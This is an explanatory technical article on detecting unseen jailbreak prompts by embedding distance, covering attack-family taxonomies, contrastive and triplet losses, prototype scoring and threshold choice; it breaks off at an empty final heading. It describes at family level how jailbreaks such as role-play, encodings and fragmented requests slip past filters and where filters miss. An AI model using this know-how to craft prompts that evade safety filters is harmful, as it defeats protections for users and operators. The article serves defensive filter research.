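# Detecting new kinds of harmful prompts by their distance to known examples

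## What does it mean to detect a kind of harmful prompt nobody has seen before?

A prompt filter is a separate component that checks a user's message before a language model answers it. It is meant to stop harmful prompts, which ask the model for something its safety policy forbids, openly or in disguise. Developers also train the model itself to refuse such requests, and people try to get around that training with prompts called jailbreaks.

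Some filters compare incoming messages with a few stored prompts that are known to be harmful. Software turns each prompt and message into a list of numbers, and the filter blocks a message when its numbers are close to those of a stored prompt. This easily catches near-copies. Designers hope that kinds of attack nobody has seen before will also be close to the stored prompts. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on how different an attack must be to count as a new kind.

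### Attack families

Researchers sort jailbreaks into attack families by the technique they use, such as role-play or encoding. A recent scheme from MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared benchmarks for AI systems, has four families, divided into eight categories and then seventeen mechanisms. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used this scheme to choose the attacks for the benchmark that the consortium published in October 2026.

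| Family | What the attacker does to the prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the surface and keeps the meaning | Misspellings, swapped letters, a paraphrase |
| Encoding Abuse | Changes how the text is represented or packaged | Unicode tricks, a request inside a structured form |
| Overt Carriers | Works on the model in plain language | An order to ignore the rules, a role-play |
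| Composition & Ordering | Builds the request from parts or exploits their order | Fragments that the model has to join |

This sorting does not depend on the kind of harm. In the benchmark's terms, a request for weapon instructions is one hazard, whether it arrives as a role-play, in scrambled letters or in pieces. The distinction matters for a filter that works by resemblance, because the numbers that represent a prompt reflect both its subject and its technique. Such a filter may stop an attack from a new family only because the prompt mentions explosives, without recognising the technique. That is useful, but it fails when the technique hides the subject.

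Some families of jailbreak also work better than others. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests to eight models with public weights, first plainly and then as jailbreaks, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time and structured wrappers 32.8%, while encodings, direct overrides and surface edits stayed between 12% and 15%. But the automated judge used to score the answers marked 37.9% of those that humans had labeled safe as unsafe. Its error rate may vary between attack types, so even the ranking is provisional.

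Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), who built the scheme, explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* how to handle an attack that fits none of its branches. The researchers first describe what is different about the attack (their example is a prompt that exploits the limit on how much text a model can take in). They then look for other attacks that rely on the same trick, add a trial branch to the tree and sort the whole collection again. They keep the branch only if it explains something that the old branches did not. MLCommons (2026) plans to keep revising the tree as new strategies emerge. A new technique can therefore circulate for some time before it has a name or a place in the scheme.

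*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) groups attacks differently, into seven families, including one for persuasion. It puts role-play and claims of administrator rights in separate families, whereas MLCommons puts role-play and direct overrides in the same one. So when a researcher reports that a filter caught "an entirely new family", the attacks may differ a lot or only a little from known ones, depending on the scheme. MLCommons covers attacks that fit in one prompt, while Giarrusso and colleagues collected 1,364 conversations in which the attack unfolds over several messages. A filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing to block in such a conversation.

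### Three meanings of "new"

An attack can be new in its wording alone. For example, someone might take a known role-play jailbreak and replace the evil scientist with a retired general. The technique is old, and the filter already holds examples of it. The line between new wording and a new technique is slightly unclear, because Maple and colleagues count paraphrase as an attack mechanism in its own right, within the Perturbation family. They classify each attack by its dominant mechanism, so a bare harmful request in softer words is a Perturbation attack, while a reworded role-play should still count as role-play.

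The situation is different when a few examples of a new family are available. The developer had none when training the filter, but a user has since reported the technique or a researcher has published it, and the operator now has perhaps five or ten examples. Detection then depends on how much of the family those examples represent.

When a new family of attacks appears and the filter has no examples of it, the filter can rely only on what it learned from other attacks. Researchers imitate this situation with a held-out family test, in which they remove every example of one family from the training data and then test the filter on that family. Some also apply the restriction to the methods they compare against. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of models that take both pictures and text, uses the version of a rival detector that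 needs no attack data and leaves out the version that does. These tests only partly reproduce a new attack, because the researchers knew the family before they removed it, and the network underneath the filter may have been trained on web text that contained similar prompts.

"Detects unseen attacks" can describe success in any of these situations, and they are not equally hard.

### Prompts as points

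An encoder is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called the text's embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the filter stores a jailbreak in which the model plays a villain, and its embedding is (4, 3). Stored prompts like this are the filter's reference examples. A new prompt with a different villain has the embedding (3, 4), and a request for a cake recipe has the embedding (−3, 4). We can draw each embedding as an arrow of length 5 from the origin.

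Filters commonly compare the directions of the arrows. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. For the two villains, that gives (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so their distance is 0.04. For the stored jailbreak and the cake, the sum is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the distance is 1. Cosine distance ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. Length does not affect it, so an embedding of (8, 6) would be at distance 0 from (4, 3).

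If the filter blocks every prompt within 0.1 of the stored jailbreak, a cut-off called the threshold, it blocks the second villain prompt and lets the cake prompt through. A harmful request written in a cipher, which the encoder places at (0, 5), also passes because its distance from the jailbreak is 0.4. It is closer to the cake prompt, at a distance of 0.2.

A prompt's closeness to known harmful examples indicates harm only if the encoder places harmful texts near each other and away from harmless ones. Developers train it to do this with triplet or contrastive losses, which pull similar examples together and push dissimilar ones apart.

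### Counting the mistakes

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it blocks, and its missed-attack rate is the share of harmful prompts it lets through. Blocking prompts farther from known harmful examples lowers the missed-attack rate but tends to raise the false-positive rate, so the two rates need to be considered together.

ROC-AUC (some papers write AUROC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

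A filter in use has one threshold, however, and that threshold can be poorly set even when the ROC-AUC is high. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a classifier on top of BERT, an older language model, to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. It does not compare distances to stored examples, but they tested it on unfamiliar attacks by holding out one type of jailbreak at a time. When training and test data came from the same mixture of types, the classifier missed 1.7% of attacks. When they held out "ethical appeal" prompts, which offer the model a moral reason to break its rules, it missed 8% of them, though the ROC-AUC was still 0.99. The classifier ranked almost all of these prompts above the harmless ones, but its threshold was too high to catch some of them.

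The classifier did better on the other four held-out types, with miss rates of 0% for two and 4% for the other two. Three of these four belong to one broader group, privilege escalation, so when one was held out, similar types remained in the training data. Ethical appeal had no such relatives, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely the classifier is to detect it. The results fit that conclusion, but they cover only five types. Some ethical appeals may also have stayed in the training data mislabeled, because a second set of classifiers, with an accuracy somewhat above 80%, assigned types to the jailbreaks that had no label. If so, the 8% understates how often the classifier would miss a type that was fully held out.

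### From closed sets to open ones

Inputs from outside the training data were a problem before prompt filters existed, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from image recognition. Most image classifiers assume a closed set, meaning that every new image belongs to one of the classes fixed in training. In open-set detection, the test data include kinds of input absent from training. In *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024) set out the standard aim, which is to minimise R_o + αR_ε. Here R_ε is the risk of error on known classes and α is its weight. R_o, the open-space risk, is the risk of accepting an input as known when it comes from the space outside the known classes. R_o is hard to control because that space is unbounded.

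Closed-set classifiers do badly on inputs that belong to none of their known classes because they typically use a function called softmax, which makes the probabilities of the known classes sum to one even when the picture shows none of them. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (Masana, Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which networks trained on handwritten digits frequently identified random noise as a digit with over 90% confidence. One early remedy added an output for "none of these", which depended on how far an input lay from the average of each class. Masana and colleagues relied on distance alone. They trained the network to gather each known class into a cluster, so that they could recognize an image as unknown if it lay far from every cluster.

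Prompt filters use the same idea, but they must also decide whether an unfamiliar prompt is harmful, because they constantly receive unfamiliar prompts that are harmless. An image system can just label an unfamiliar traffic sign "unknown".

### Near or far

Classical open-set recognition identifies an input as unknown when it lies far from every known class. A filter with harmful reference examples reverses this test, so it catches an unknown attack only if the attack lands near one of them. For example, the cipher prompt at (0, 5) lies more than 0.1 from both the stored jailbreak and the cake. Given the same embedding and a threshold of 0.1, a classical detector would flag the prompt, but the resemblance filter lets it through.

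Whether a new attack lands near known harmful prompts or far from them is an empirical question, and work on images gives some reason to expect both. Masana and colleagues trained a network on the digits 2, 6 and 7 and then showed it other images. Photographs of house numbers, pictures of everyday objects and plain noise mostly landed away from the three clusters of known digits, but the unfamiliar digits 5, 9 and 1 landed too close to them. Such closeness is a problem for an open-set detector, which must recognize the new digits as unfamiliar, but it could help a harmful-prompt filter, because a new attack that resembles old ones may land among them. Harmless prompts that resemble old attacks, such as a novelist's question about poisons, may land there too. An experiment with three digits is also weak evidence about language, and some attackers deliberately write prompts that are far from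 known examples. Giarrusso and colleagues describe encoding and obfuscation as ways of producing requests unlike anything in a model's safety training.

Training a model to push known classes apart may also change where unknown inputs land among its embeddings. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) studies a detector that recognises applications from encrypted network traffic by comparing each input with prototypes, the average embeddings of known classes. Distance to the prototypes picked out unknown applications better than softmax did, with a ROC-AUC of 0.929 against 0.855. But when the researchers removed the training objectives that push classes apart, the distance score improved from 0.919 to 0.949. Their explanation is that spreading out the known classes covers more of the space, so an unknown input more often lands near some prototype. If the same happens with prompts, pushing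 classes apart would not clearly help a harmful-prompt filter, because the prototype nearest to a new harmful prompt may be a harmless one.

Instead of the classical rule, Brignac and Mahalanobis use one similar to the prompt filter's. They average the embeddings of a training sample of unknown images into a prototype and call a new image unknown if it lies near the prototype. With "harmful" in place of "unknown", this is a filter with reference examples. The method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.975 on one set of small photographs and 0.724 on a harder set with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, where every rival method also scored poorly. However, the training sample came from half of the unknown classes in each dataset, so these results are closer to the case where a few examples have arrived than to the case where there are none.

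By 2025 researchers were applying both rules to jailbreaks. The far rule needs no harmful examples, since it can flag whatever lies far from ordinary prompts, but this causes false alarms. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports that a detector trained only on harmless inputs flagged harmless material from unfamiliar fields, such as questions about medical images, as malicious. The near rule avoids this mistake if the encoder places unfamiliar harmless prompts far from the harmful examples and unfamiliar attacks close to them.

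## How do triplet and contrastive losses arrange prompts by distance?

A general-purpose encoder's distances are a poor guide even to meaning. *CoSENT* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that BERT's embeddings crowd into a narrow cone. Most pairs of texts then have a small cosine distance, whether or not they are related, and BERT can measure sentence similarity less accurately than much simpler models.

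Developers therefore train the encoder further on labeled prompts. They choose a loss, a formula whose value is high when the embeddings are badly arranged, and repeatedly adjust the encoder to lower it. Losses differ mainly in how many prompts they compare at once and in whether they set target distances or only require some prompts to be closer together than others.

### Pairs

The pairwise contrastive loss compares two examples at a time. In the form that Masana and colleagues used for their images, it is

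L = ½(1 − y)D² + ½y · max(0, m − D)²

D is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. The label y is 0 if the examples belong to the same class and 1 otherwise. m is a distance called the margin.

For two examples of the same class, only the first term remains. It reaches zero when the two embeddings coincide, so training pulls them together until they do. For examples of different classes, only the second term remains, and training pushes their embeddings apart until they are at least m apart. A network trained this way is called a Siamese network because the same encoder processes both examples.

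### Triplets

The triplet loss compares three examples: an anchor a, a positive p from the same class and a negative n from another class. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used it to train a face-recognition system:

L = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + m)

The two squared terms are the squares of the straight-line distances from the anchor to the positive and to the negative. The loss is zero once the negative's squared distance exceeds the positive's by at least the margin m, which FaceNet sets at 0.2. FaceNet also scales every embedding to length 1, so the squared distance between two embeddings at an angle θ is 2 − 2cos θ, which is twice their cosine distance.

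Suppose the anchor is a role-play jailbreak at 0°. The positive, another jailbreak, lies 40° to one side, and the negative, a novelist's question about poisons, lies 30° to the other. The squared distances are 2 − 2cos 40° ≈ 0.47 and 2 − 2cos 30° ≈ 0.27, so with a margin of 0.2 the loss is 0.47 − 0.27 + 0.2 = 0.40. Training moves the anchor and the positive towards each other, and the anchor and the negative away from each other.

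Suppose that after some training the positive is at 15° and the negative is at 70°. The squared distances are about 0.07 and 1.32. The sum 0.07 − 1.32 + 0.2 is negative, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer moves any embeddings.

With the pairwise loss, the two jailbreaks 15° apart would still have a loss of about 0.03, so training would keep pulling them together. Schroff and colleagues preferred triplets because they let pictures of one person stay spread out as long as pictures of other people are farther away. This could also suit jailbreaks, which vary a great deal, but Schroff and colleagues did not test the two losses against each other.

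In *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) compared a triplet network with a Siamese network, using measurements of computer network traffic rather than prompts. The task was to tell ordinary traffic from several kinds of attack. They trained the triplet network the way earlier researchers had trained Siamese ones, with 30,000 triplets fixed in advance, and classified new traffic by its distance to randomly chosen training examples. They scored both networks by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught), averaged over the classes. The triplet network scored higher at every training size, from 10 to 160 examples of each attack.

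Their paper also reports a wider gap on the harder of two datasets, where the triplet network reached an F1 of 0.78 and the Siamese network 0.64 with 10 examples of each attack. But the triplet network also had a better way of choosing triplets and a different decision rule, so the gap can't be attributed to the loss alone. A nearest-neighbor classifier using the raw measurements, with no encoder, scored 0.76. On the easier dataset, it beat the triplet network until there were 40 examples of each attack.

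The results favor triplets over pairs when examples are scarce, at least for network traffic. But every attack class in these tests was also in the training data, so the results do not show how either network would place a new kind of attack.

### Whole batches

A triplet contains only one positive and one negative. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020), the loss compares the anchor with every other example in the batch, the group of examples that the network processes in one training step. For one anchor it is

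L = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(a·p/τ) / Σₓ exp(a·x/τ) ]

The anchor's embedding is a, and p runs over the embeddings of its |P| positives, which are the other examples of its class in the batch. The x in the denominator runs over everything in the batch except the anchor. All embeddings have length 1, so a·p is the cosine of the angle between a and p. The temperature τ is greater than 0, and a small value exaggerates the differences between cosines. The fraction is the share of the anchor's total similarity that falls on one positive, and the loss is low when the positives make up most of the total.

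With τ = 0.1, the jailbreak at 40° from the anchor and the novelist's question at 30° give a fraction of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. With the jailbreak at 15° and the question at 70°, the fraction is 0.998 and the loss is 0.002. Unlike the triplet loss, this loss never reaches zero.

Small changes to the loss formula can affect accuracy. When Khosla and colleagues averaged over the positives inside the logarithm instead of outside it, accuracy on a large image-recognition test fell from 78.7% to 67.4%.

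They applied the loss to the output of a small extra network on top of the encoder and removed that network after training. This worked well because they then trained an ordinary classifier on the encoder's output. A filter that decides by distance needs more care, because the loss shaped distances in the extra network's output, and the encoder's output may group prompts less cleanly by distance.

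### Ranking pairs

Huang and colleagues object that "same" and "different" are coarse labels. Two sentences labeled "different" may still share a topic and most of their words, and a loss that drives them far apart removes a real similarity. They trained encoders with a pairwise loss that pushed mismatched sentences apart until their cosine fell to a chosen floor. Raising the floor from −1 to 0.9 let mismatched sentences stay very close. On PAWS, a dataset with many mismatched sentences that look alike, this raised the rank correlation between the encoder's cosines and the correct labels from 6.5 to 75.2, where 100 is perfect. On SICK-R, a different kind of dataset, the same change made little difference (59.1 against 57.7).

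Their own loss, CoSENT, therefore prescribes no distances. It requires only that pairs with a higher label have a higher cosine than pairs with a lower one:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(λ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Each s is the cosine of one pair of texts. The sum runs over all combinations in the batch in which pair j has a higher similarity label than pair i. If the cosines are in the right order, sᵢ − sⱼ is negative and the term is small, but if they are in the wrong order, the term grows quickly, at a rate set by λ. In *LANE* (2025), where the task is to separate the senses of a word, the network learns λ during training. The general text encoder in *Piccolo2* (2024) uses a temperature τ instead, so λ is 1/τ.

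In the running example, the two jailbreaks have a cosine of 0.77, while the anchor and the novelist's question have a cosine of 0.87. The two jailbreaks should have the higher cosine, and with λ = 10 the loss is log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. The supervised contrastive loss with τ = 0.1 has the same value, because the two formulas are identical when an anchor has one positive and one negative.

They differ once there are more prompts. CoSENT also compares pairs that have no prompt in common, and its labels can have more than two levels. *Piccolo2* argues for keeping these levels where a dataset has them, because converting graded scores into triplets loses information.

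### Hard negatives

A triplet with zero loss does not change the encoder. Many triplets soon reach zero loss, since almost any encoder can place a jailbreak closer to another jailbreak than to a cake recipe. Training then depends on hard negatives, which are examples of the other class that look much like the anchor.

Schroff and colleagues searched for hard negatives during training. They filled each batch with around 1,800 pictures, including about 40 of each person in it, and computed the embeddings. Then they used every pair of pictures of the same person and searched the batch for a picture of someone else that lay close to the anchor. Searching the whole training set would have taken too long and could also have made training worse, because mislabeled and badly lit pictures would have dominated the selection. Prompt data carry the same risk, because a jailbreak mislabeled as harmless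 will look like an excellent hard negative, and training will push it away from other jailbreaks.

The hardest negatives can also ruin a network early in training by causing it to place every picture at the same point. All distances are then zero and every triplet has a loss of exactly 0.2, which is lower than the 0.40 of the badly ordered triplet above. To avoid this, Schroff and colleagues chose semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but by less than the margin. A positive at 30° and a negative at 35° would qualify, with a loss of 0.27 − 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.11. In a test on one dataset of network traffic, Wilkie and colleagues also got the worst results from training on only the hardest triplets. Training on every triplet in the batch was slightly better than semi-hard selection in most settings.

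The supervised contrastive loss does some of this selection by itself. "Supervised Contrastive Learning" (Khosla et al.) shows that a negative influences the anchor in proportion to its share of the total similarity. In the running example, that share is 0.73 when the novelist's question is at 30° and 0.002 when it is at 70°. But the weighting applies only to prompts in the batch, so if the training data contain no harmless prompts that resemble attacks, the loss has no hard negatives to emphasize.

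Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are important for training a filter. Suppose the harmful examples include "How do I kill my neighbor and get away with it?" and the harmless ones are all recipes and travel plans. The encoder can separate the two groups by the word "kill" alone, and the filter will then block a system administrator who wants to kill a frozen process. If the administrator's question is added to the training data as a negative, the encoder has to use the rest of the sentence to lower the loss. Latent Guard, a filter for image-generation prompts, was trained with safe counterparts of harmful prompts. The PAWS result is a reason not to push such look-alikes too far apart, though, because a loss that requires a large distance between nearly identical sentences can damage the whole arrangement.

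Attacks that resemble harmless prompts are the other half of the problem. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used a triplet loss to retrain a language model itself instead of building a filter. Ordinary harmful requests were of limited use because most models already refuse them, so the researchers trained a small attack network, inserted between two of the model's layers, to produce harmful internal states that looked benign. They retrained this network from time to time as the model changed. The developer of a filter could similarly generate disguised jailbreaks, but would have to produce actual text, which is harder than altering numbers inside a model.

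### Three ways to label the same prompts

All of these losses depend on someone deciding which prompts belong together. A developer can label prompts as harmful or harmless, by attack family, or by harmful concept, meaning the subject of the request. The choice changes which prompts training pulls together:

| Two prompts | Harmful or harmless | Attack family | Harmful concept |
|---|---|---|---|
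| Role-play about explosives; cipher about explosives | Together | Apart | Together |
| Role-play about explosives; role-play about phishing | Together | Together | Apart |
| Cipher about explosives; role-play about phishing | Together | Apart | Apart |
| Role-play about explosives; harmless role-play about a dragon | Apart | Apart | Apart |

Binary labels (harmful or harmless) match the decision the filter makes and are the cheapest to collect, but they ignore differences between families of harmful prompts. An encoder that put every jailbreak at a single point, far from all harmless prompts, would achieve the lowest possible loss, yet an operator couldn't tell from an embedding which technique an attacker had used. The triplet loss pushes less toward this outcome than the pairwise loss because it stops pulling harmful prompts together once the margin is met, so some differences between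 families may remain.

Other researchers have accepted this loss of detail or even wanted it. Brignac and Mahalanobis trained their image encoder to separate known from unknown and used a second network to tell the known classes apart. Simko and colleagues pulled all harmful internal states towards their average because they wanted the model to answer every harmful request the same way, for example with a refusal.

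Binary labels don't require the encoder to learn a feature that all attacks share, which would help it detect unseen attacks. A large network can instead learn role-plays and ciphers as two unrelated patterns and map both to the same region. An attack that fits neither pattern won't necessarily be mapped there.

Family labels group attacks by technique, regardless of subject. They suit a filter that stores prototypes, such as the jailbreak detector JDPI, because each family can have its own prototype. But they also make attacks from different families negatives for each other, so the harmful prompts end up in separate clusters. Nothing in the loss pulls prompts that use a new technique towards any of these clusters. Such prompts may still land near one by chance, but unfamiliar harmless prompts may too.

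An encoder trained with concept labels should place a request for explosives in the same region whether it is written as a role-play or as a list of fragments. This may help detect new techniques applied to familiar subjects. The method still fails when a disguise hides the subject, and it does not help with kinds of harm missing from the list of concepts.

Harmless prompts pose a separate problem under all three schemes because they hardly form a class. A recipe and a bug report have little in common except that neither is an attack. Masana and colleagues had the same problem with images from outside their known classes. They pushed these images away from the known clusters but did not pull them towards each other, so that they would not form one artificial class. In their digit experiment, the unfamiliar digits 5, 9 and 1 landed too close to the known clusters until the researchers used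 0, 3, 4 and 8 as outside examples.

A filter could treat its harmless prompts in the same way. But in the experiment, the digits 5, 9 and 1 also moved away, although none of them were among the outside examples. If the known clusters are harmful prompts, a new kind of attack that has something in common with the harmless examples might move away from those clusters too.

CoSENT would allow a compromise between the schemes. A developer could assign a similarity of 2 to two prompts from the same attack family, 1 to two harmful prompts from different families, and 0 to a harmful prompt paired with a harmless one. Training would then push the encoder to place harmful prompts closer to each other than to harmless ones, and prompts from the same family closer still. The developer would need to test whether this places new families any better.

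### The same case in several formats

A developer can also group prompts more finely, by individual case. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and produced several versions of each: a user's prompt, a model's answer, a conversation, a log of an AI agent using tools, and a log of several agents working together. In their supervised contrastive loss, the positives are versions of the same case with the same safety label. Different cases are negatives for each other, even when both are harmful. The loss therefore teaches the encoder to ignore format, but it does not gather harmful prompts into one region.

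They trained an existing filter with 0.6 billion parameters on this loss and two others. One trains a classifier to label each text safe or unsafe, and the other keeps the classifier's confidence in line with its reliability. The classifier makes the final decision, not the distance to stored examples. They tested the filter on one benchmark with agent logs in a new layout and two that require judging behavior against a policy supplied with the text.

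To see what each part contributed, Pham and colleagues trained versions without it, a procedure called an ablation. The average F1 over the three benchmarks, here on a scale to 100, was:

| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| All three losses | 68.7 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 48.2 |
| Without the confidence loss | 69.2 |
| Without either | 55.7 |

Removing the contrastive loss lowered performance by 20.5 points. Removing the confidence loss as well recovered 7.5 of those points, so the confidence loss seems to hurt performance when the contrastive loss is missing. When neither version used the confidence loss, adding the contrastive loss improved performance by 13.5 points. That gain is still substantial, and it is probably a better estimate of what the contrastive loss adds to an ordinary classifier.

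The contrastive loss also changed the distances as intended. Pham and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbor of each text from 100 cases they had kept for tuning. In the original filter, the neighbor was another version of the same case 3% of the time. Training without the contrastive loss raised this to 18%, and training with it raised it to 43%.

Replacing this loss with a triplet loss worked about as well, with an average F1 of 69.1. So did consistency regularization (68.4), which generally penalizes a model for treating versions of the same input differently. A loss based on one prototype per case scored 65.6, but using one prototype per class scored only 49.6. In this experiment, the exact formula mattered less than the grouping, and the coarsest grouping did worst. This is some evidence against pulling all harmful examples towards a single average, although the filter had to handle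 new formats rather than new attack techniques.

That difference limits what we can conclude about unseen attacks from the 20.5 points. A request to leak protected data is the same request in a prompt and in an agent's log, and the encoder had already trained on examples of how such versions correspond. Pham and colleagues do not claim robustness to new safety domains or to kinds of failure missing from their data. They would have needed a held-out family test covering every format to provide evidence about a new attack family.

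## How does distance to a few examples become a decision to block?

Pham and colleagues' filter used a trained classifier to decide whether to block a prompt. A filter that decides by distance needs a rule that combines a prompt's distances to the stored examples into one score, and a threshold for that score. Two filters with the same encoder and the same examples can classify the same prompt differently if their rules differ.

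### Individual examples

The simplest rule uses only the closest harmful reference. If x is the embedding of the new prompt, r₁ to r_N are the embeddings of the references and d is cosine distance, the filter blocks the prompt when

min d(x, rᵢ) ≤ t

where t is the threshold. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, applied this rule with 13,811 stored English attack prompts and a general-purpose multilingual encoder, which they did not train any further. They hoped to catch attacks that someone had translated into Russian, Chinese or Arabic. Their filter uses cosine similarity instead of distance, so it blocks a prompt when the highest similarity reaches the threshold, which amounts to the same thing.

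Under this rule, a single bad reference can do a lot of damage. If someone stores a harmless question as an attack by mistake, the filter will block every prompt close to it. Averaging the distances to the k nearest references makes the score less dependent on any one of them:

(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Suppose one prompt is at distances 0.08, 0.35 and 0.40 from its three nearest references, and another is at 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24. The first prompt is more suspicious if only the nearest reference counts. Averaging the three distances reverses the order, because the first prompt then scores 0.28 and the second 0.22. Averaging helps if the reference at 0.08 was mislabeled, but if that reference is the only stored example of a new technique, averaging weakens the effect of the one useful match.

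### Averages and spread

A filter can also compare the prompt with a prototype, the average of a group of references. This takes fewer comparisons, and a mislabeled example moves the average only a little. But harmful prompts are varied, so one prototype may represent them badly. The jailbreak detector JDPI (Qiu and Li, 2026, *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*) therefore uses several. It sorts the harmful and harmless examples separately into groups of similar embeddings, using the k-means algorithm, and gives each group its own prototype. Qiu and Li try between 4 and 12 groups for each class and keep the number that separates the groups most cleanly.

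A prototype records where a group lies but not how far it spreads. Mahalanobis distance takes the spread into account:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the group's average and C is its covariance matrix, which records how much the examples vary in each direction and how variation in one direction is related to variation in another. Suppose a group has a standard deviation of 0.3 in one direction and 0.05 in another, and variation in one is independent of variation in the other. A prompt that lies 0.3 from the average in the first direction has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.3/0.3 = 1. A prompt that lies 0.15 from the average in the second direction has a distance of 0.15/0.05 = 3, so it fits the group less well even though it is closer to the average.

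C is hard to estimate from a few examples. For embeddings of 768 numbers, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, too many for a few dozen prompts to determine. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which proposes a replacement for an earlier detector called JBShield, avoids this problem by first reducing each prompt to a much smaller table of numbers. Each number is the cosine between one of the protected model's internal states and the direction in which harmful prompts typically differ from harmless ones. The new detector needs at least 40 prompts for calibration, none of them jailbreaks. It measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of openly harmful requests, and looks for prompts that fit neither group.

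### Harmful against harmless

JDPI measures two distances: d_h to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b to the nearest harmless (benign) one. A two-class softmax turns them into a harmfulness score between 0 and 1:

p = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)]

T is the temperature. For a prompt with d_h = 0.30 and d_b = 0.45, at T = 0.1, the two exponentials are e⁻³ ≈ 0.050 and e⁻⁴·⁵ ≈ 0.011. The score is 0.050/0.061 ≈ 0.82. It is not a probability in the everyday sense, and nothing in the formula guarantees that 82% of prompts with this score are harmful. A higher temperature pulls the same prompt's score towards 0.5:

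| Temperature | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | Block | Block | Block | Pass |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | Block | Block | Pass | Pass |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | Block | Pass | Pass | Pass |

At a threshold of 0.5, the temperature makes no difference, because the filter blocks whatever is at least as close to a harmful prototype as to a harmless one. For any threshold τ, the formula can be rearranged to show how much closer the prompt must be:

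d_b − d_h ≥ T · ln(τ / (1 − τ))

At T = 0.1 and τ = 0.8, the required gap is 0.14, so the prompt's gap of 0.15 is just large enough to block it. A temperature of 0.3 with a threshold of about 0.61 requires the same gap and therefore blocks the same prompts. Changing the temperature doesn't affect the ranking of prompts or the ROC-AUC, but it can change many verdicts if the threshold isn't reset.

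The relative rule helps with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. For example, the system administrator's question about killing a frozen process might lie 0.08 from a harmful prototype and 0.02 from a harmless one. A filter that blocks everything within 0.1 of a harmful prototype would block it. Its relative score at T = 0.1 is 0.35, so it passes at a threshold of 0.5. This works only if the harmless examples include something similar.

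The rule is less convincing for prompts unlike anything stored. A prompt at 0.90 from the nearest harmful prototype and 1.05 from the nearest harmless one resembles neither class, but it has the same gap of 0.15 as the prompt at 0.30 and 0.45, so it gets the same score of 0.82. The filter therefore blocks it on thin evidence, whether it is a new kind of attack or an unfamiliar harmless request.

### Choosing the threshold

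Developers usually choose the threshold using labeled prompts that are in neither the reference set nor the final test set. The choice depends on which measure they try to maximize. Qiu and Li tried seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0 and seventeen thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90, and kept the pair with the highest accuracy. Accuracy gives equal weight to a blocked harmless prompt and a missed attack, and between 52% and 63% of the inputs in their test sets were harmful. A threshold chosen that way is unlikely to suit a service where attacks are rare. Qiu and Li also note that they have not fully measured how sensitive JDPI is to these settings.

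*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) chose the threshold that maximized Youden's J, the share of positive examples above the threshold minus the share of negative examples above it. Unlike accuracy, J does not depend on how many examples of each class the data contain, but maximizing it can still allow many false alarms if they come with enough extra detections. Alanova and colleagues instead looked for the threshold that caught the most attacks while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 1%.

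These aims can lead to very different filters. Alanova and colleagues also list results at other thresholds, including these for English prompts from the dataset that supplied their references:

| Similarity threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.790 | 27.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.725 | 78.0% | 28.4% |

Lowering the threshold by 0.065 nearly triples the share of attacks caught, but the filter then blocks more than a quarter of harmless prompts. Youden's J rises from 0.26 to 0.50, and accuracy on a set split evenly between attacks and harmless prompts would rise from 63% to 75%. A developer who followed either measure would choose the lower threshold, but few operators could accept blocking so many harmless prompts.

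The right threshold also depends on the prompts, because cosine similarity has no natural cut-off that works across datasets. On a second benchmark, made up mostly of attacks in familiar formats, a threshold of 0.600 caught 98.7% of English attacks and blocked 0.4% of harmless prompts. On the first benchmark, the filter already blocked 28.4% of harmless prompts at 0.725, and it would block far more at 0.600.

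### The cost of more examples

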